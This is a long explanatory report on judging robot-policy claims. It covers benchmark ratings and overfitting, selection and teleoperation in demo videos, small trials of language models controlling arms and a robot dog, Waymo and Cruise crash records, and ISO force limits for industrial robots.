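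Playground projects that level within a year if progress continues at the pace seen since September. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would complete only about a quarter of these tasks by then. The faster projection is based on less than three months of progress, much of it from two models released within eight days of each other, so it is largely a guess.

The rating also needs some caution because pooling benchmarks assumes that a policy's strength carries over from one to another. RoboColosseum's rankings of trained VLAs on four types of robot agreed only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Playground also sells evaluations to model developers, so it benefits from attention to its index. Neither concern makes the ranking wrong, and RoboColosseum independently found language models at the top, although it tested older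 ones.

### Overfitting and worn-out robots

A policy can learn to do a task well at one station without doing it equally well elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues recorded the training demonstrations for their fixed tasks at the test site, with the same robot. The 93.6% for π0.5 on the YAM arms was therefore measured in a room that appeared many times in the training data. This is a fair test for a factory that will collect its own demonstrations on site, but not for a family that expects the robot to work out of the box.

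Public leaderboards also carry the risk that developers will keep adjusting a policy to the known starting arrangements. RoboDojo publishes its main arrangements but also checks each entry on hidden ones. RoboChallenge has fixed arrangements too, and its team had not seen any overfitting by October 2025. That is weak evidence, since only five policies had taken the full test. RoboArena is harder to exploit because evaluators keep inventing tasks. Atreya and colleagues still warn that any measure can lose its value once people aim for it. They thought this was less likely while policies performed poorly, but policies have improved a lot since then.

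Playground found that GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points higher than expected from its coding ability, and believes that companies are now training language models specifically to control robots. Such training could make the models better at controlling robots in general. But if the training used tasks like those in the benchmarks, it would raise the rating more than it improved performance on other tasks. The public results are not enough to tell these two effects apart.

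Ageing hardware affects central sites most. A leaderboard may compare a policy tested in July with one tested in December, after thousands of grasps have worn the gripper. Blind side-by-side comparisons largely avoid this problem. A central site has to replace worn parts with identical ones, which is why RoboChallenge prefers robots that will stay in production for years. The site can also rerun an old policy periodically. If the policy's score has dropped, the organisers know that the station has changed.

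### Who pays for the trials

In RoboArena, an evaluator who runs one comparison of other people's policies earns a credit for one comparison of their own policy. This takes about as much work as testing in their own laboratory, but the policy gets tested in many more places. Several institutions also donate comparisons for researchers without a robot. The system is cheap, but it depends on enough laboratories continuing to take part.

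RoboColosseum has a grant from Singapore's National Robotics Programme and promises 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners. RoboDojo's leaderboard belongs to a non-profit foundation that accepts no commercial funding or sponsorship. The robotics company Dexmal built RoboChallenge with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* page describes a new public benefit corporation that has open-source testing software and invites developers to have their models and robots evaluated.

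Conflicts of interest can come from working on both a benchmark and a policy, as well as from money. Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine worked on both RoboArena and π0.5. Several of RoboColosseum's creators, including Haoquan Fang and Jiafei Duan, also built MolmoAct2, the best VLA in RoboColosseum's blind comparisons. Blinding keeps evaluators from favouring a colleague's policy, but it doesn't affect decisions made before the trials. For two of the three types of arm, all the VLAs in those comparisons had trained on data from the MolmoAct2 project, which may have suited MolmoAct2 best. When every policy trained on the same new demonstrations instead, π0.5 did better than MolmoAct2 on all three types of arm.

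## Demonstrations and single case reports

Most people first see a new robot policy in a video. An honest video shows that the robot did the task at least once, in that room and with those objects. A case report, which in medicine is a detailed account of a single patient, can show the same by describing one or a few runs of a robot. Neither gives a useful success rate, but one success refutes the claim that no robot can do a task, and one failure refutes the claim that a robot always can.

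### How much one success proves

A single demonstration is enough to establish some claims, such as how fast a robot has run. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. One demonstration of a household chore is less informative, because a buyer wants to know what the robot will do on most days, in homes other than the one filmed for a demonstration. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University contrasts sprinting on a predictable track with handling laundry, where picking up one corner of a T-shirt makes the rest of it move.

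Viewers tend to infer too much from a robot's shape. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a dancing person can. Sergey Levine, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, says a robot may manage to pour wine in one demonstration, but pouring from any bottle into any glass in any room is much harder.

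One success gives very little information about the success rate, even when nobody has picked out the best attempt. In September 2026, Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University gave GPT-6 Astra a recording of a person doing a new task. Astra then made a robot arm do the same task on the first try, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese article about the model. For one success in one trial, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

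Most videos tell viewers even less, because the developer can keep trying until the robot succeeds. If a policy's true success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In 20 attempts, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one good video. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time will almost always produce one. A good video is only about 1.14 times as likely with the better policy, so it barely helps to tell the two apart. If the developer had announced a single attempt beforehand, a success would have been 9.5 times as likely with the better policy.

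This selection can happen even if no developer hides anything. If a hundred people each try a new model once and only those who succeed post a video, everyone else sees only successes. After Astra's release, Williams found demos of the model slicing cucumbers, driving a car in a parking lot and solving a Rubik's Cube in simulation. These demos are good evidence that the model can attempt many kinds of task, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails, because people have less reason to post failures.

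### Editing, speed and prepared scenes

Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key, one of the challenges in a set called the Robot Olympics. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed what robots could do in 2026, puts the company's average reliability on these challenges at about 52%. Someone who saw only the successful videos would probably guess higher. The robot also turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to Epoch AI that it had trained on that particular lock. If so, the video is weak evidence that the robot could unlock other doors.

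Attentive viewers can sometimes see how a demonstration was prepared. In a video from the University of California, Berkeley, a robot helps assemble a simple IKEA shelf by positioning planks. A person drives all the screws, and the last plank has handles made for the robot to hold. This is a reasonable way to study one part of a hard problem, but viewers may wrongly remember that the robot built the shelf itself.

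Robots in Epoch AI's review were typically three to ten times slower than people, and many developers speed up their videos. The playback speed changes during SkildAI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case, so Epoch AI could say only that the robot seemed at least three times slower than a person. Cuts can also hide the robot dropping an object or a person putting it back.

A simulator video can hide much longer delays, because the simulator may have paused while the model computed. Huxiu describes one such experiment, in which Astra controlled the leg joints of a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and needed 250 commands for about five seconds of walking. If each command took two seconds to compute, those five seconds took more than eight minutes to produce.

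### Was a person controlling the robot?

A video of a teleoperated robot shows that its arms and hands can do the task, but provides no evidence about the policy. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that viewers should be very sceptical unless a company or paper explicitly says that the robot was completely autonomous. Even then, outsiders usually cannot verify the claim.

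In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus humanoid was handing out water bottles at "Autonomy Visualized", a company event in Miami, when it raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Some observers thought the robot seemed to be copying a person taking off a virtual-reality headset, which teleoperators often wear. Tesla made no immediate comment, according to Particle.news' *Tesla’s Optimus Falls at Miami Demo, Fueling Questions Over Teleoperation*. Elon Musk had said that AI controlled Optimus in an earlier video of it doing kung-fu moves, but that was a different demonstration.

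The gesture makes teleoperation plausible but does not prove it, because a policy trained on recordings of teleoperators might also reproduce a movement they often made. Tesla could have settled the question by publishing a log of the commands the robot received and their sources.

The company Figure answered similar suspicions in more detail in May 2026, after it livestreamed its humanoids sorting packages at its headquarters. It had aimed for an eight-hour shift, but the robots continued for more than 24 hours. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports chief executive Brett Adcock's count of over 30,000 packages with "zero failures". Some viewers thought the robots' hand gestures showed human control. After about 50 hours, Adcock replied that there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that a robot raises its left hand out of the way every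 time it turns left for packages, according to The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026).

Viewers can check this explanation by watching whether the gesture comes with every turn. If it does, that would fit a learned habit better than a bored operator, although it wouldn't rule out occasional help. The livestream also avoids several weaknesses of ordinary demos, because Figure announced the target in advance and couldn't cut out failures. It is closer to a long series of trials, though all were run under the same conditions.

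The meaning of "zero failures" is less clear. Epoch AI put the reliability of a Figure robot doing similar work in an earlier one-hour uncut video at just over 95%, because the robot sometimes struggled before recovering. At 95%, the robots in the livestream would have mishandled about 1,500 of the 30,000 packages. The newer policy may have been much better, or Figure may have counted only breakdowns as failures. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* also lists off-camera resets among the details a warehouse operator would want to know. Even without teleoperation, staff could still have picked packages off the floor.

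### The painted bridge and the puzzle piece

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI employee Thijs Simonian connected the model to an SO-101, a robot arm that costs around $150. He gave it paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra planned where to put the brush and used a camera to monitor the canvas as it painted. A video of the demonstration spread quickly, helped by a repost from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who asked for a painting of his own.

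Simonian was fairly open about selection. He showed all five attempts, though the last was by far the best known. But painting tolerates small errors. A bridge is still recognisable if a brushstroke lands three millimetres too far to the left, and nobody had defined beforehand how good the painting had to be. A viewer could easily conclude that a model that can paint like this must also have the fine control to plug in a charger.

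Robocurve, the testing company that appeared among the benchmark organisers, then ran two small tests with a pair of physical YAM arms. Astra saw the scene through three cameras and set each gripper's position directly. These are the results, with 95% confidence intervals computed by the Clopper-Pearson method:

| Task | Successes by Astra | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a red block in a bowl | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75–99.9% |
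| Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1–32% |

Both rates are uncertain because each comes from only 20 trials, but their uncertainty intervals are far apart. Astra usually found the puzzle piece, gripped its knob and carried it close to the slot, then failed to push it in. With a progress score, it would have received credit for most of the task. A bowl, by contrast, is much wider than a block, so the gripper can be a centimetre off and still succeed.

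These numbers make the painting easier to interpret. They are consistent with a model that is good at understanding a scene, planning and correcting visible errors, but not at the last few millimetres of contact. The bridge mainly required the first three abilities, so although it was a real achievement, it gave little reason to expect success with the charger.

The puzzle test also produced two successes, and a video of either could have spread online as the bridge did. People who saw only that video would not have known about the other 18 attempts.

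The arms may have caused some of the failures. Robocurve's robots were a different model from Simonian's, and small errors in an arm's position matter far more for a tight slot than for a bowl. If people teleoperating the same arms could fit the piece every time, Astra would be the likelier cause. Specialised policies also struggle with this stage. Huxiu reports that a Physical Intelligence policy could easily pick up a screwdriver but needed further reinforcement learning to line it up quickly and accurately with a tiny screw.

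Robocurve's block test also included Claude Fable 5.1, which succeeded in 8 of 20 trials. If the two models were equally good, a gap of 11 or more successes would occur less than once in a thousand such comparisons, so Astra was almost certainly better at this task with this set-up. In earlier tests with Robocurve's software, Claude Fable 5 sometimes did better than open VLAs such as MolmoAct2 on simple tasks, according to Y Combinator. The software records full transcripts, which can show where an attempt went wrong.

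Comparisons can be misleading when the developer chooses how the rival controls the robot. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed Trossen robot. When Astra controlled the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it could only choose from ready-made movements using written descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of trials on the simpler test. A developer who wanted to make a new policy look good could compare it with this second version and truthfully say it had beaten Astra.

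Toropov's 90% also gives some support to the block result, because it comes from a different team and robot. At about $5 per attempt, a 20-trial test costs $100 in model fees alone, which helps explain why so many early results came from only a few trials. The roboticists Williams interviewed disagreed about what the results meant for the future. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought a single large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement, while Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes. Forty grasp attempts cannot settle that disagreement, and the larger tests of autumn 2026 are a better guide to how the models compare.

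### A robot dog and a glass door

Besides their simulated tests, Berman and colleagues at Anthropic let several language models steer a physical robot dog, the Unitree Go2, by sending commands to its walking policy. In one task, the robot started with its back to an overturned table about 25 feet (7.6 metres) away, which was marked with a large blue X. It had to find the table and stop within a metre of it.

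One run began with the robot facing a glass door opposite the table. The model in control, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw the table's reflection in the glass and headed quickly for the door. The team stopped the robot before it did any damage. The description of the simulated version of this task includes a table and a random starting direction, but no glass door.

Claude Opus 4.6 made a different mistake while steering the robot round the office. The team had drawn a green cross at the centre of the camera image to help it steer. When a small rubbish bin appeared ahead, the model reasoned that the bin was to the left of the cross and therefore out of the way. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the team intervened.

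In another run, the cross had helped Opus 4.6 correct the robot's course. The model noticed that the corridor was drifting to the left of the cross and concluded that the robot was facing too far right. In simulation, the cross had made little difference on average. The two physical runs suggest a possible reason: an aid can help in some situations and do harm in others. Two runs are far too few to confirm this, but they give the team something specific to test.

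Berman and colleagues say they couldn't run many physical trials, because a robot can do only one at a time, and that what they saw broadly agreed with their simulated results. For example, many models stopped too far from the table both in simulation and in the physical trials. This agreement is a judgement about the kinds of mistakes the models made, which is much weaker evidence than a paired evaluation with scores. Every model the team tried also failed to complete a loop of the office corridors, whatever extra tools it had. Several models got lost in similar ways, which makes these failures more informative than one odd run.

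The glass-door incident doesn't show how often Grok 4.1 Fast mistakes a reflection for the real thing, and the model was not among the twelve in the simulated tests. But a developer can now add glass doors to a simulator, run a few hundred trials with each model, and check the worst cases on a robot. Until someone has investigated, one near-collision is reason enough to keep this system away from glass, although one safe walk past a door would be a poor reason to let it roam the building.

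### Questions to ask about a robot claim

Some of these questions come from Fung's article, and the others follow from the cases above:

- How many times did the developer try, and what happened in the other attempts?
- Did a person steer the robot, correct it or reset anything, including off camera?
- Is the video uncut and at normal speed?
- Had the policy trained in this room or with these objects?
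- What counted as success, and did someone write that down beforehand?
- Did any rival policy get the same task, the same robot and an equally good way of controlling it?
- Can the robot handle an unfamiliar object and recover from its own mistakes?
- How long can it work before a person has to step in?

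## Records from robots in use and the tests that safety rules require

Records from a robot at work can show how long it runs before a person has to step in, which a video rarely does. They can also show problems that laboratory tests would probably miss, such as a failure that happens once in thousands of hours, a joint that wears out, or a bystander who does something no tester imagined. Driverless cars have by far the best public records of this kind. Makers of factory and household robots publish very little, and the safety rules for those robots rely mostly on measurements taken before the robot starts work.

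Rare events become visible as a fleet grows. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Phil Koopman expects every tenfold increase in the number of robotaxis to turn a new set of rare situations into regular problems. Suppose the software fails in a situation that arises once in 10 million miles, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. Ten cars would meet that situation about once in 20 years, a thousand cars five times a year, and a million cars about 14 times a day.

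Koopman gives the example of a robotaxi from Waymo, Google's sister company, that could not cope when a grass fire closed a road near San Francisco. A police officer had to get in and move it. Koopman points out that grass fires in California are easy to foresee, so the company could have tested for this one beforehand. Some surprises in use happen only because developers left foreseeable situations off their list of things to test.

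### How far a driverless car has to drive

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no worse. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. As with failure-free trials in a laboratory, the tester needs this to be 5% or less, which gives

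n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) = 275 million miles.

A hundred cars that drove day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. That is the best case, because any death makes the test longer. An exact calculation for small numbers gives these distances:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
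| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Showing that driverless cars are better than people takes much longer if the difference is small. Let λ_H be the human death rate and λ_A the rate for the driverless cars. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ_A × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_H − λ_A)]².

If the cars are 20% safer, this comes to about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. If they are 5% safer, it comes to 215 billion miles.

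*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this formula and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo assume a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is right, but it hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, since the cars would have about 99 fatal accidents over that distance. It matters more for very safe cars. If driverless cars were 90% safer than human drivers, the formula would require only 70 million miles. Human drivers have almost an even chance of covering that distance without a death, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the driverless cars were safer.

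APM Research Lab gives a more recent US average for human drivers of 1.24 deaths per 100 million miles, which would lower the required failure-free distance from 275 million miles to 242 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and that regulators would have to learn from pilot projects as the cars went into use. This is roughly what happened, though fleets are now much larger than the two assumed. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes less than a year and a half, but driving 11 billion takes 55 years.

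Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can produce useful evidence about them much sooner. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would need to drive 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement in reported injuries, and Waymo has driven more than that.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes whoever was at fault. The numbers below follow from its published differences and percentages:

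| Type of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Even in the first row, with only three crashes, the reduction is clear. That count is compatible with a true average of between 0.6 and 8.8, so if the expected number of 58 is right, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

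Most of the difficulty is in estimating that expected number. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. Finally, it raises the injury figure for human drivers, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

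The unit of comparison matters too. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two vehicles have crashed, which is one per 100 miles. A company counts every crash that involves one of its own cars, so its rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. Comparing it with human drivers' crashes per mile would make the robotaxi look almost twice as bad.

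The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, so the researchers went through 736 crash reports from several companies and kept the 22% describing crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

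The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's own figures largely because it includes minor crashes. For crashes with injuries, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Other researchers might have judged that a few more or fewer crash reports should count, but they would have had to include about three times as many Waymo crashes to eliminate the 68% reduction.

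### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is a low standard for judging a robotaxi's safety. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that the average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in 20-year-old cars, while a robotaxi is new and full of safety equipment. A robotaxi could be safer than this average and still be less safe than a sober taxi driver in a new car. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody publishes the mileage of sober drivers or taxis in enough detail to compare robotaxis with them. Both points are fair. The published figures are useful to a city that wants fewer injuries, but less useful to a passenger who is choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a careful friend.

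*Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode, adds that robotaxis drive some of their miles empty. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which lowers the injury count and probably makes Waymo's driving look a little safer than it is. But an airbag can open in a car with nobody in it, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. Without the correction for unreported injuries, Waymo would still have roughly 75% fewer injury crashes.

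The episode also raises the possibility that robotaxis endanger others by stopping or braking for no good reason. If so, other vehicles should hit them from behind unusually often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. That share does not show that Waymos brake needlessly, because a car that rarely causes crashes will mostly have crashes that others cause.

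Waymo's figures allow a better check of whether sudden braking leads to more crashes from behind. Over the distance its cars have driven, human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, and Waymo had 88. Each such crash normally involves one car that hits and one that gets hit, so average drivers would have been hit about 85 times. If nearly all of Waymo's 88 were cases of being hit, as the review suggests, people run into its cars from behind about as often as into any other car. Sudden braking could still have a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

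It is harder to know how far the record applies to the future. Koopman notes that every software update, new vehicle and new city makes past miles less predictive of future ones. The 271.3 million miles were driven with many versions of the software, so they are evidence about the company's development process more than about the cars now on the road. Hardly any of those miles were driven in snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts are concerned that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand.

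Atlanta offers some evidence on new cities. Waymo (2026) first included it in June, and by the end of that month the cars there had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, so the absence of serious crashes could easily be luck.

The record of deaths is still too short to show whether driverless Waymos have a lower death rate than human drivers. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both crashes, another road user ran into the Waymo. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit for the death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The true rate may well be far below the human one, as the figures for serious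 injuries suggest.

An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman imagines driverless cars cutting US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every victim a child on a crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept that as progress. Waymo's record so far shows no such pattern, with 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Still, US investigators opened an inquiry in 2026 after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Koopman also lists cases of robotaxis passing stopped school buses or blocking fire engines, which can be dangerous without appearing in a count of injuries.

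### What the Cruise collision revealed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another one. In this case the software had wrongly registered a side impact and did not recognise that a person was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a crash. The company estimated in its recall notice that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

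Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then. If such collisions happen once in 10 million miles, a fleet has a 61% chance of driving 5 million miles without one. If they happen once in 100 million, the chance is 95%. So the earlier driving record gave almost no information about this fault.

A simulator could have reproduced the situation if anyone had thought of a pedestrian under the car. After the accident, any developer could add it to a list of tests. Finding new situations to test is one of the main uses of accident records, and it does not depend on statistics. Developers can also add a test for a glass door like the one Grok 4.1 Fast nearly steered a robot dog into, although in that case the team was standing by.

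Evidence from robots in use also depends on honest reporting. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks after the collision, partly because the company had not made the dragging clear to officials. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Autonomous Vehicle International still cites Cruise's mishandling of its data in arguing that the US lacks a coherent national safety policy for self-driving cars.

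US rules require self-driving car companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so a high crash count could mean that a fleet is dangerous or just that it drives a lot. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority also criticizes this omission in *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

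### Factory, warehouse and humanoid robots

No maker of humanoid robots publishes anything as detailed as Waymo's crash data. In November 2025, Figure reported that its robots had worked at a BMW factory in South Carolina for 11 months, run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. The same month, Agility Robotics announced that its humanoid Digit had moved 100,000 plastic boxes in a warehouse in Georgia. These totals are much better evidence of endurance than a short video, but to calculate reliability, a buyer also needs to know how many parts the robot dropped or misplaced and how many times a person had to help.

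Even if Figure's robots had needed no help in those 1,250 hours, the record would show with 95% confidence only that they need help less than once in 417 hours, or about 42 ten-hour shifts. If 1% of the placements had failed, there would have been about 900 failures. A factory could tolerate that if a person nearby could straighten the part in a few seconds, but not if each failure stopped the line for ten minutes.

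Figure did report that the forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, was the part that failed most often. A developer could hardly have learned that from 50 laboratory trials, and certainly not from a simulator in which joints don't wear out.

Older industrial robots have been in use for decades, but the public information about them mostly covers accidents. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Nobody knows how many hours people spent near robots in those years, so a death rate cannot be calculated. The count is also weak evidence about generalist policies, because most of these robots repeated a fixed movement behind a fence.

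Companies have understandable reasons to keep failure records private, since competitors and customers would read them. They could still give the records to an insurer or an outside tester, or publish totals. A useful minimum would be the software version and the number of hours worked, tasks attempted, failures, and human interventions, with a definition of each. RoboColosseum's plan to publish every trial, including failures, would be a good model for robots in daily use.

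### How hard a robot may push

Safety rules for industrial robots require limits that hold whatever the policy does, and they mostly don't cover how good the policy is. The main international standard is ISO 10218, which came out in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the tool, the object and the surroundings.

One way to protect people is to stop the robot before anyone can reach it. A sensor monitors the area, and the installer calculates how far away it must detect a person. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption, covers 0.8 m in those 0.5 seconds, and the robot covers 0.3 m. The sensor must detect the person at least 1.1 m away, plus an allowance for measurement errors. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping time to 0.6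 seconds, the distance grows to about 1.5 m. Someone has to measure the stopping time on the real machine and check it again as the machine ages.

For robots that work so close to people that contact is possible, the 2025 edition adopts the limits in ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016. That document allows a steady force of 140 newtons on the hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 65 newtons on the face. The limit for a brief impact is twice as high on most of the body, but the document does not allow for impacts to the face. Pressure has separate limits because a thin edge hurts more than a flat surface at the same force.

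An installer can first estimate a safe speed. If F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part, and m_H and m_R the moving masses of the body part and the robot, then

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

For a hand, the document assumes a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. With a moving robot mass of 12 kg and a force limit of 280 newtons, the arm may hit the hand at up to 1.35 m/s. The chest is softer, at 25,000 N/m, but much heavier, at 40 kg. It cannot move out of the way as a hand can, so the speed limit falls to 0.58 m/s.

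This is a physics calculation with simplified numbers, and the installer then has to check it by measurement. The robot runs into a device with a force sensor and a spring about as stiff as the body part, and a pressure-sensitive film records where the force concentrates. If the device measures 320 newtons and the calculation gave 270, the installer has to go by the measurement and slow the robot down.

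A separate safety controller normally enforces these limits, so they still apply if the policy makes a mistake. This means nobody has to prove anything about a neural network with billions of parameters. But the installer measures forces with a known tool and known objects. A generalist policy may pick up a cup and then a kitchen knife, which can cause a serious wound at a force that would be harmless with a cup. Unless the robot is unable to get hold of a knife, people have to trust the policy to handle it safely.

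### Robots that fall over when they stop

Cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safe because its brakes hold it in place, but a humanoid without power falls over. If a 70 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 joules, compared with the 6 joules carried by the 12 kg arm from the example when it moves at 1 m/s. An emergency stop could therefore hurt someone more than the movement it was meant to prevent.

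ISO 10218 was not written for robots that have to balance actively, on legs or on wheels. A separate standard meant to cover industrial robots of this kind, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft in 2025, and ISO standards often take about three years from the start of a project. Until a standard exists, a maker has to make its own case that the robot is safe, or keep people away from it. Makers have mostly kept people away, by putting humanoids in fenced areas where a fall can damage only the robot and the goods.

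The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction to the original text. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must examine safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This rule may well apply to a neural network that decides whether a person is close enough for the robot to stop, though it is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose parameters stay fixed after sale. The rule is less likely to apply to a policy that only moves cups while a conventional controller limits speed and force. A company may therefore have to prove much more about a small network that detects people than about the large one that moves the arm.

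### When regulators accept a simulator

Rules for automated driving go further. No limit on contact force would make it safe for a car to hit a pedestrian, so the authorities have to judge the driving itself. They cannot stage every situation on a test track, so the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles accept simulated tests if the manufacturer first shows that the simulator is credible. Under United Nations guidelines, which take the same approach, credibility depends on what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces physical results, whether its data and code are sound, whether its users know how to run it, and whether it suits the purpose.

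Checking a simulator's accuracy requires a real car. Suppose a simulator assumes that a car can brake at 9 m/s² on a particular road, but the real figure is 8 m/s². From 50 km/h, the simulated car stops after 10.7 m and the real one after 12.1 m. If a pedestrian is 11 m ahead, the simulated car stops 30 cm short, while the real car hits the person at about 15 km/h. A few braking tests on a track would expose the error and let the manufacturer correct it.

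The physical tests also limit the conditions for which the simulator's results count as evidence. Braking tests on dry asphalt don't show that its results for ice are accurate. A high correlation with the physical results is not enough for approval either, because a simulator that always underestimated stopping distances by 1.4 m could rank ten braking systems perfectly, and one that hits people could still pass. The simulator's error also has to stay below a tolerance set beforehand in metres or seconds.

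ISO 10218 has no comparable procedure for accepting simulated trials of a generalist policy. One would be possible for simple tasks, but friction and soft objects are harder to simulate than braking, and the simulated camera images given to the policy would also need checking. Even for cars, credibility checks cover only the situations in which someone chose to compare the simulator with physical tests. Braking tests with an upright dummy would not have shown whether Cruise's simulator correctly modelled a person under the car.

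### Tests that would injure people

Testers most need to understand the most dangerous events, but they may not stage them with real people. They can't ask a child to run out in front of a car, or a volunteer to stand where a humanoid robot might fall. Instead, they use dummies in place of people, measure force with instruments, and vary the speed, distance and timing in simulation.

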